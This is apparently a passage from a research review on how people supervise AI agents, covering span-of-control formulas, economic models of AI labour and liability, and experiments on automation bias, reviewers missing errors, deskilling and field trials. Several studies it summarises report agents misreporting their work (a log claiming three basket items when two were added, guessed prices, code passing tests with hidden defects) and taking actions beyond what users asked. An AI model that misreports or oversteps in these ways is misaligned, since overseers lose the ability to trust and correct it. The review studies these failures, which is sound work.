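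Even people who always return to the same agents need time to reorient. Crandall and colleagues point out that a robot's performance may keep falling during this time. If switching adds one minute to each interaction, the span in the example falls from five agents to four. Olsen and Goodrich expect the effort per robot to rise as the team grows, because the user must remember each robot's state.

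The largest loss may come from agents that have stopped without anyone noticing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to the formula:

*span = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. A drone that needed help waited an average of 35 seconds when the person was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the person had not noticed the problem. Including these waits reduced the calculated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that helped them plan. The reduction was smallest for people whose software armed and fired the weapons by itself unless they objected within 30 seconds. Other people had software that recommended changes to the schedule,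 and some of them became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble.

Only three people used each kind of software, so the percentages are rough. Everyone had four drones throughout, so Cummings and Mitchell used the waiting times to calculate how many drones one person could supervise, rather than adding drones to find out. A software agent that stops can send an alert, which should shorten unnoticed waits, but an agent that keeps working without detecting its mistake won't send one.

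People can also return to an agent too early. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can run alone from how long its user thinks it can. They found that the two most common formulas overestimate how many robots one person can supervise, and that the error grows with the gap between the user's estimate and the robot's ability. A better agent may therefore save little attention until its user learns how long to leave it alone. For software agents, the formula's inputs, including how long agents wait for answers, have to come from usage records.

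### Experts who handle the exceptions

Many firms already reserve their experts for problems that others cannot solve. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924 that he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions". *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains why this makes sense when it is hard to find out who can solve a problem. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to specialists.

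Suppose each worker handles one problem a day, escalates a share *q* of them, and takes up a fraction *h* of the expert's day with each question. The expert's day is full when

*number of workers = 1 ÷ (h × q)*

If a question takes a tenth of the expert's day (*h* = 0.1) and workers escalate one problem in five (*q* = 0.2), the expert can support 50 workers, who together bring ten questions a day. If workers escalate only one in ten, the expert can support 100. This is the span formula in another form, since each of the 50 workers takes up 2% of the expert's time.

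Better agents may not double the number each expert can supervise, because the firm can give them harder tasks. Suppose the agents escalate 10% of their tasks instead of 20%. If the firm then assigns harder tasks until they escalate 20% again, each expert can again supervise only 50 agents. If the harder questions also take twice as long to answer, the number falls to 25. The firm may still gain because the harder tasks are worth more, but it needs more expert time per agent.

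The formula also assumes that workers know when they are stuck. An AI agent may return a wrong answer without escalating the task, so somebody has to check the tasks it appears to have solved. If a check takes 5% of the expert's day and every task gets one, an agent that escalates 20% of its tasks takes up 7% of the day, and the expert can support about 14 agents instead of 50. Halving the escalations then raises the number only to about 17, so shortening the checks saves far more attention than reducing escalations.

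*Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) reports that the early empirical studies, which examined firms staffed by people, confirmed many of the theory's main implications.

### Machines as workers and as experts

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to this model. People differ in the share of problems they can solve, while all AI agents can solve the same share. An autonomous agent can work on problems itself or advise someone who is stuck, while a non-autonomous agent can only advise. In the main version, there are more AI agents than people can work with, but more worthwhile problems than people and agents together can attempt.

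If an autonomous AI is about as capable as an ordinary worker, the best experts switch from helping people to helping AI agents. Some of the better workers become experts to replace them, and those who remain workers get help from less capable experts and solve fewer problems. If the AI is as capable as an expert, it advises the least capable workers, and the weaker experts return to routine work.

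People whose ability matches the AI's lose income in both cases, because they compete with it directly. The most capable people gain, and the least capable gain only if the AI is good enough. An expert who helps AI agents earns

*number of agents × (expert's success rate − agents' success rate)*

The agents' own success rate is subtracted because they would achieve that much without help, and the owner of the computing power charges for it. For an expert who can solve 90% of all problems, with *h* still at 0.1, the results are:

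| | Agents solve 60% | Agents solve 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per expert | 25 | 50 |
| Questions per day | 10 | 10 |
| Questions the expert solves | 7.5 | 5 |

Better agents double the number of agents one expert can supervise but reduce the number of solutions the expert adds by a third. The expert still takes ten questions a day, but the agents now solve the easier ones themselves, so the expert can solve fewer of the questions that remain. An expert who could solve everything would add ten solutions a day with either the weaker or the better agents. Supervising more agents therefore does not necessarily make an expert more valuable, since the expert's pay also depends on how far their ability exceeds the agents'.

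With a non-autonomous AI, a person still has to carry out every task. The least capable people benefit most, because they get free advice and don't have to compete with the AI. The most capable earn less than they would with an autonomous AI, and total output is lower because some computing power is idle. Ide and Talamàs conclude that restricting autonomy would make pay more equal but reduce output.

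They use the distinction to reconcile two sets of findings. Studies of AI assistants often find that beginners gain most, but after ChatGPT appeared, advertisements for entry-level office jobs fell while those for senior jobs rose. Their explanation is that the assistants are non-autonomous, whereas employers expect AI to do junior work by itself. This fits the findings, but job advertisements can fall for many other reasons.

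The model also ranks all problems on a single scale of difficulty, so anyone who can solve a hard problem can solve every easier one. But AI systems often fail at things people find easy, so less capable people may have more to contribute than the model allows. The model also treats people's abilities as fixed, so it doesn't account for the missing junior loop that worries Catalini and colleagues.

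### If computing power becomes abundant

In the main version of this model, everyone has work because there are always more problems to attempt. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, asks what happens if computing power outgrows the supply of problems. If the AI is autonomous, computing power becomes free and agents take every available task. People less capable than the AI lose their jobs, and most of the income goes to whoever owns the tasks. More capable people still handle the exceptions, but fewer of them as the AI improves.

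If every task still requires a person, human time limits how much gets done. All the income then goes to workers, and their wages become more equal, since expert knowledge adds less when excellent advice is free. Garicano gives the example of radiology, where AI systems beat radiologists on some tests by 2017. Demand and pay for radiologists were nevertheless at record levels in 2025, because variation between real cases and liability questions kept a person involved in each case.

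Firms can also create new tasks for agents, but each one has what Garicano calls a packaging cost. This is the cost of turning a vague need into a task an agent can attempt, including specifying the job, supplying the data and verifying the result. Suppose a solved task is worth $100 and an agent solves 80% of them, so an attempt is worth $80 on average. If packaging costs $30, firms create tasks until they have used up the spare computing power, which then earns $50 per attempt. People's time keeps its value because it saves computing power. If packaging costs $90, a new task would lose money, so firms create none and the agents take over the existing ones.

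Garicano treats the packaging cost as constant, which is doubtful. Much of it is the cost of instructing and checking, and if people have to do this work, it will get more expensive as tasks multiply and human attention becomes scarce. New tasks would then be created more slowly, though the people who package them would be well paid. If agents learn to package tasks too, the cost could stay low, but much of the demand for people would disappear. The result also guarantees only that wages stay above zero, which is weak reassurance for someone much less capable than the AI.

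### Buying and bargaining through agents

A firm must also decide which work to do itself and which to buy. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using a market is expensive. Buyers have to find suppliers, negotiate, write contracts and enforce them. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents could do much of this at very low cost, which would shift the boundary between firms and markets.

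Suppose a firm can do a job itself for $1,000, including $200 to coordinate its own staff. An outside supplier charges $850, and finding and supervising the supplier costs another $200. Buying would cost $1,050, so the firm does the job itself. If agents reduce the cost of finding and supervising the supplier to $50, buying costs $900 and becomes the better choice.

But agents can also make coordination cheaper inside the firm. If that cost also falls to $50, doing the job in-house costs $850, which is again cheaper than buying. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, think firms may grow for this reason. Agents exchange information almost instantly, and their designers may be able to prevent them from shirking. A large firm can also copy an improvement to all its agents. Both predictions follow from Coase's reasoning, and which is right depends on whether agents reduce costs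 more inside firms or in markets. Nobody has measured this across an economy, and trials of agents that trade cover only small parts of it.

Making transactions easier also creates congestion, as Shahidi and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 50 people apply for a job, each spends an hour on the application, and the employer spends 10 minutes reading each one. If agents write the applications, the 50 applicants save 50 hours. But applying is now so easy that 500 people do it, and the employer's reading time rises from about 8 hours to 83. The extra 75 hours of reading exceed the time the original applicants saved. Shahidi and colleagues cite reports from firms that receive several times more applications than in earlier years. Employers also learn less from each application, because a careful letter no longer shows that the applicant made an effort.

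They expect platforms to respond with charges or limits. The internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge automated visitors for each page they read. A small fee would discourage mass applications, but it would burden unemployed applicants more. Employers could instead have agents read the applications, which would save time, but the applications still wouldn't show how much effort each applicant had made.

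Better-informed buying won't necessarily lead to low, uniform prices either. Price differences between sellers largely survived the internet, which many economists had expected to eliminate them. This was partly because sellers made their products and prices harder to compare, and Shahidi and colleagues think sellers may make comparison harder for agents too. Much also depends on who provides the agent. One that belongs to a shopping platform may steer customers towards whatever earns the platform most. An independent agent can compare platforms, but the platforms may restrict its access.

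### Identity, records and liability

Markets depend on laws, written for people and companies, about who can own property, make contracts and go to court. A company usually has to register before it can sue or be sued, which gives others the confidence to deal with it. Hadfield and Koh argue that AI agents need something similar, so that anyone who deals with one can find out who is responsible for it.

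One approach would be to register every agent to a person or company that is liable for all its actions. Hadfield and Koh point out that the law rarely holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and that people who act through a human agent are usually liable only for acts within the agent's authority. This limit is hard to apply to an agent whose only instruction was to make a million dollars. The alternative is to make the agent a legal person, like a corporation. It would then need assets that a court could seize, because otherwise someone who won a case against it could not collect any damages.

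Records of agents' past behaviour could also discourage misconduct, but Hadfield and Koh see drawbacks in keeping them forever. Customers might all choose the few agents with long, good records, and an agent might lose all its business over one accident. Governments could license agents for work such as law or finance, as they license people. Hadfield and Koh's chapter is mainly a list of questions for economists and leaves most of the design open.

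Copying creates another problem that rules for individual agents may not solve. If 1,000 clerks each have a 1% chance of making a certain mistake and err independently, about ten will make it. If 1,000 copies of one agent have the same 1% chance but all respond in the same way, there is a 99% chance that none will make the mistake and a 1% chance that all will. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but an economy can absorb ten at once much more easily than 1,000. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this difference.

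### Agents that delegate to agents

A person who has more agents than they can supervise can put other agents in charge of them. Someone with five coordinating agents, each in charge of ten others, nominally supervises 55. But the person has no more attention than before, so they mostly see five summaries. Tomašev and colleagues point out that coordinating agents may also become bottlenecks.

Suppose a company asks agent A to organise a conference. A delegates the travel to agent B, which delegates the visa checks to agent C. A has no contract with C and may have no way to observe it, and B may withhold C's identity. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report on C's work. A then only has to judge whether B is a competent monitor, perhaps using a certificate from an independent body. The signature proves that the report came from B, but not that it is correct.

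Liability would follow the contracts in the same way. If C overlooks a visa requirement and the company loses money, A would claim against B, and B against C. B could not escape A's claim by blaming C. This works only if each of them can pay. If the loss is $10,000 and B has deposited $1,000 as security, A cannot recover the other $9,000 unless an identifiable person or company is responsible for B's debts.

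Responsibility also becomes more diffuse because each agent sees only part of the task. Management scholars use the term "zone of indifference" for the instructions a subordinate carries out without question. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a chain of compliant agents will pass along a slight misunderstanding, since each request looks harmless by itself. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving what the person meant, the chance after five handovers is 77%. By then, the person cannot reasonably audit every step.

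Some protection requires no human attention during the run. B can give C only the permissions C needs for its part of the job, so that C can read the travellers' nationalities but not use the company's credit card. For the rest, Tomašev and colleagues propose liability firebreaks, points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person for renewed authority.

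An agent's owner would presumably charge for accepting the liability, as an insurer does. When agents stop to ask for approval, they use up the attention that the chain of delegation was supposed to save. If 50 agents each ask twice a day, and each request deserves 10 minutes, reviewing them properly takes more than 16 hours a day, so the person will approve most of them unread. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want routine steps to go ahead without interruption, and want to require people to give reasons when they approve risky or uncertain ones. Otherwise the person at the top may become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for decisions they had no real power to control.

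## Experiments on people who monitor and check automated work

Calculating how much to delegate requires an estimate of the share of mistakes a person catches, and most models assume a value. Psychologists have measured this share since the 1940s, at first with people who watched dials and radar screens. In recent experiments, people check the work of AI agents or decide whether to follow an AI system's advice. The share of mistakes they catch ranges from under a tenth to nearly all, and their confidence is a poor predictor of how many they catch.

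### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British radar operators on patrol aircraft missed more German submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his 1948 clock test, participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and had to report its occasional double steps. Their detection rate fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a survey of later research. Many laboratories have since found the same decline, called the vigilance decrement, and at least half of it typically comes within the first 15 minutes.

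*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of experiments, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline in vigilance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they watch. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from its background, or they may see it just as well but want stronger evidence before they report it. Two experiments published in 1963 gave opposite results on this question. Watchers may also look away or think about something else for a while, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the first two causes. Wanting stronger evidence is partly reasonable, because someone who has learned that signals are rare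 should doubt a faint one. People who first practised with frequent signals later detected more of them, even when signals had become rare, so planting known errors in a reviewer's training may help.

The decline in detection over a long watch matters mainly for someone who follows an agent's live run to stop harmful actions before they happen. Most people who supervise software agents do not have to watch this way. It is also unclear how the decline applies to a person supervising several agents. In one experiment, participants watching three displays began to miss more signals almost immediately. In others, with between 6 and 36 sources, performance hardly declined over several hours, although participants missed many signals throughout.

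### Reliable machines and competing tasks

Unlike the clock test, the two experiments that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran in 1993 included a machine to detect faults. The 40 participants used a simple flight simulator. In the first experiment, they steered by hand, managed the fuel and monitored an automatic system that was supposed to deal with engine faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Those with the constant system noticed only about a third of the faults it missed, while those with the alternating system noticed about four-fifths. In the second experiment, participants only had to monitor the automatic system, and they noticed nearly all of its failures whether or not its reliability changed.

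Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that automation complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. In their account, people shift their attention from the task that the machine usually does correctly to the tasks that nobody else will do. This is often sensible, as it was for the poor checker in Huang and colleagues' model. But it is a problem for delegation, because people use agents mainly to free up time for other tasks.

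Parasuraman and Manzey linked complacency to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In both, people give too little attention to evidence that the machine has made a mistake. The older experiments mostly tested whether people noticed a fault on a dial. People who delegate to an AI agent usually have to judge finished work instead, with a record of how the agent produced it.

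### What people miss in an agent's records

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested how well people find errors in an agent's record of its actions. The researchers, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and lists each step it takes, with summaries and screenshots.

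In the first study, participants ran three agent tasks at the same time: putting a pizza in an online shopping basket, collecting all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and calculating how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could step in at any time, but among completed attempts, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations were wrong. In the aquarium task, the agent's most common mistake was guessing the youth price when it could not find it. This happened to six participants, of whom only three noticed, and none of those three then found the correct answer. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the basket in the browser had gained only two.

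Participants complained that the records were long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to evidence, and a checklist of requirements with the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist, though the displays came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants' comments suggest that they often accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable. This may explain the flowchart's low score, since it showed the steps but not how well the agent carried them out. The checklist took the longest to use, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the other two.

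For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record, so clicking any requirement led to the relevant screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
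| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display helped people find errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but it did not help them find more errors. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy improved slightly only because people accepted two right answers that they had rejected with the standard display.

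The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a right one, so doubt was a useful reason to check again. With the new display, this difference disappeared. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the cause was the green check marks, which appeared next to every requirement the agent had recorded as met, even when the agent was wrong. There were only eleven cases per display, and the estimated range for the effect on confidence only just excludes zero. Some participants also used the browser to redo the whole task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they would not go to such trouble in everyday life.

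### Defects that pass the tests

Code seems easier to check than a web search because a programmer can run it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic tests and had a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

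Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the tests, but much of it could not have revealed the defect. For example, one program that was supposed to total a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would expose this defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and did not see what it meant.

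Azevedo's formula for the minimum amount of review depends on the share of errors that reviewers fix. In the earlier example, reviewers fixed 65% of errors, so reviewing everything could raise an agent's accuracy from 55% to 84%. If reviewers fix 39%, accuracy could reach only 73%. But the defects in this experiment are not typical, because the researchers designed them to pass the tests. The share that participants fixed also varied by task, from 75% in the easiest to 8% in the hardest.

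Confidence was again a poor indicator of missed defects. When participants missed the defect, they still rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also went without typing for a larger share of the time (62% compared with 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. An employer who measured supervision by counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore reward the less careful reviewers.

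Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. These results support the assumption in several economic models that people check work well because they can do it themselves, and suggest that practice at delegating doesn't substitute for that skill.

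After seeing which of their first three programs had worked, participants improved from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second. They chose better tests and interpreted the results more accurately, but did not check more often. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, and one participant admitted to suspecting "a trap in the questions". Still, the result fits Mackworth's finding that feedback helps. Outside a laboratory, a silent defect may go unnoticed for months, so the reviewer gets no such feedback.

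A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. This is weak evidence, because the second figure comes from six people and, over the whole experiment, participants did about as well after a visible failure as before one (40% compared with 39%). The effect is still plausible, given what Parasuraman and others found about steady reliability.

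### Approving actions during the run

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of ordinary tasks. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action before the agent took it. For another group, an AI model reviewed the actions. The rest wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

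Participants who wrote their own rules in advance blocked only about 40% of the agent's overreaching actions, compared with about 60% for participants who decided on every action and about 54% for the AI reviewer. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions until the agent was running. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in their group.

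The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but total time was not reliably shorter once Yan included the time spent writing them. The three arrangements differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger. Some participants may also have been happy with an action they had not asked for, which would make the approval less of a mistake than the count implies. But even the most careful group approved about three of the seven actions, on a day with only 18 decisions.

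### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Doctors have more expertise in the work they check than most people who approve an agent's actions, and they have strong reasons to get it right. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

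The doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where everyone had correct advice, the doctors with flawed advice averaged about 62% on the other three.

The trial had no group without AI. It shows that errors in the advice lower doctors' scores, but not that the doctors with flawed recommendations would have done better with no advice. Those doctors received misleading advice on three cases and also missed the correct advice that the others received. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, compared the same people before and after they used AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential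 than the other students did, so they could tell that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better. The students were not yet treating patients, and the comparison was not randomised.

People also ignore good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The combination works better in narrower tasks, such as detecting breast cancers and growths in the bowel, where randomised trials have found that AI assistance helps doctors. Doctors therefore need to know when to follow the advice, rather than just follow it less often.

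Warnings about an AI's accuracy can help people check its work. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 doctors six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained serious errors that had been inserted deliberately. Half the doctors were also told how accurate ChatGPT usually is on a standard test, and saw an accuracy score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

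This is encouraging, because the warnings take almost no human time. They also direct attention to particular cases, whereas the green ticks in the Microsoft study reassured people about whatever the agent had recorded as done. However, the researchers had inserted the errors. Other language models may recognise inserted errors more easily than a model's own mistakes, some of which they are likely to share. The light would be green for any error that all the models missed.

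### Discriminatory recommendations

People overseeing a system may notice its recommendation and still not correct it because of their own preferences. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied this at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a set of sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the researchers paid the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had done.

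About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI system that did not use the applicants' gender or nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. They did not follow either very closely, and chose the applicant with the clearly better grade only about 55% of the time. Yet the recommendations changed the overall pattern of choices. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one. The fair system did not remove the bias over nationality.

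These professionals often overrode the recommendations, but partly to suit their own preferences, which influenced their choices just as much with an AI system as without one. Frequent overrides therefore do not prove good oversight. Laws that rely on overseers to prevent discrimination assume that people will override an unfair system more often than a fair one, but these professionals did not. The EU Policy Lab (2025), also part of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

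The experiment paid people for choosing productive applicants and reliable borrowers, so it did not test overseers whose job was to look for discrimination. Most of them would have earned more by following either system in every case. These incentives are arguably realistic. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants said that they represented their employer's point of view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and for information on how their past decisions had turned out.

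### Loss of skill

All these experiments test people with the skills they have now. Bainbridge worried that supervisors lose their skills when a machine does the work, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this is already happening to people who oversee AI agents. Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen, and hospitals routinely record how often each doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

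Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI, some before their clinics introduced an AI system and some afterwards. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. The natural interpretation is that doctors who had become used to the AI's markings on the screen looked less carefully without them.

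The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Anything else that changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload, could have lowered the rate. Sánchez considers the result a signal that needs further testing rather than a demonstrated effect. The study also doesn't show how long any effect would last.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5%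 with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Neither group's change from before to after was statistically significant.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The doctors in the *Lancet* journal's study were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a habit of waiting for the machine's signal, since a loss of knowledge would presumably last longer.

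The Norwegian trial could have missed a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in the earlier study. These doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which took some of them about two years, so their normal improvement could have hidden a loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

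AI might help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. However, the study was retrospective and compared only six doctors.

Delegation in colonoscopy is also mild, because the doctor still guides the camera, looks at the screen and removes the growths, and so keeps most of the practice. Someone who has an agent write a whole legal draft or computer program gets much less practice and might lose more skill, but usually has time to look things up when checking the result. The colonoscopy studies do not show whether the lost practice matters more than the time to look things up.

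### Stakes, experience and freedom to choose

Laboratory experiments can show that a particular display or error rate changes what people notice, because they hold everything else constant. They are a much less reliable guide to how many errors a typical user misses at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, complain that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks that have little to do with overseers' actual work.

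People might check real work more carefully than they check work in an experiment, because more is at stake. Nobody lost money over the unpaid refunds in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, and one participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and did not deserve much effort. But laboratory participants also know that someone is studying them, and they see far more errors than most users do. Half the answers in the third Microsoft study were wrong. If an agent were wrong once in a hundred times, users would have much less reason to check its work, and research on vigilance suggests that they would miss a larger share of the errors.

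Most of these experiments also lasted only one to a few hours, often with an agent that the participants had never used. Several people in the first Microsoft study expected to learn over time what the agent could and could not do, and then to check only where it was weak. Usage records give this some support, since experienced users interrupt their agents more often. But long experience could equally make people complacent, as it did in Parasuraman and Manzey's review, and experiments this short cannot show which effect is stronger.

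Participants also can't choose how to supervise. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they watched an agent more or less closely depending on the risk, the task's complexity, their trust in the agent and the time available. Choosing how to supervise may matter more than skill at spotting errors. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-using agents, in which the choice of method affected how many harmful actions users were exposed to more than it affected how well users corrected them.

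Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment required every participant to use the agent for every program, and the beginners fixed only one silent defect in six. Outside the laboratory, people can decide what to delegate. A beginner at work could write the refund calculation by hand, ask a colleague to review it, or give the agent only tasks whose results they know how to test.

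## Field trials of time saved, teamwork and trade by agents

In a field trial, researchers randomly choose who works with an AI system, or on which days, and then compare the results of real work, with patients, paid projects or people's own belongings at stake. The cleanest trials are in medicine, because it is easy to count the patients a doctor sees and the scans a radiologist reads.

### Eye examinations without a specialist

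In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) tested a system that examines people with diabetes for retinal damage, which can lead to blindness, and decides by itself whether they need a specialist. The trial took place in a clinic in Bangladesh where three specialists had more patients than they could see. Over 105 clinic days, every eligible patient had the automatic examination. On 51 randomly chosen days, patients whom the system cleared finished their visit without seeing a specialist. On the other 54 days, everyone saw a specialist as usual. Nobody told the specialists which kind of day it was.

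| | Days without AI decisions | Days with AI decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist hours | 819 | 763 |
| Diabetic patients who saw a specialist | 920 | 858 |
| Diabetic patients who saw only the AI | 0 | 331 |
| Diabetic patients per specialist hour (daily average) | 1.14 | 1.59 |

The specialists saw about 1.12 diabetic patients an hour with or without the system, so practically the whole 40% gain came from the 331 patients who never reached them. Together, the specialists still worked about 15 hours a day, and other people in the queue took the freed places. With the system, the clinic served 59 patients a day instead of 50.

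During the visit, nobody rechecked the patients the system had cleared, which is why it saved so much time. Measured against human graders, it recognised 93.9% of patients with disease and correctly cleared 84.0% of those without. At these rates, about 5 of the 331 patients it cleared would have had disease, and about 60 of the 140 it referred would not. A specialist would discover each unnecessary referral by examining the patient. The missed patients would have to wait for their next screening, although a specialist might have missed some of them too.

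The trial covered one disease in one health system. Fewer than half of the clinic's diabetic patients were eligible, because the AI tool is only meant for people without symptoms or a history of that disease. Some of the researchers also worked for Digital Diagnostics, which makes the tool.

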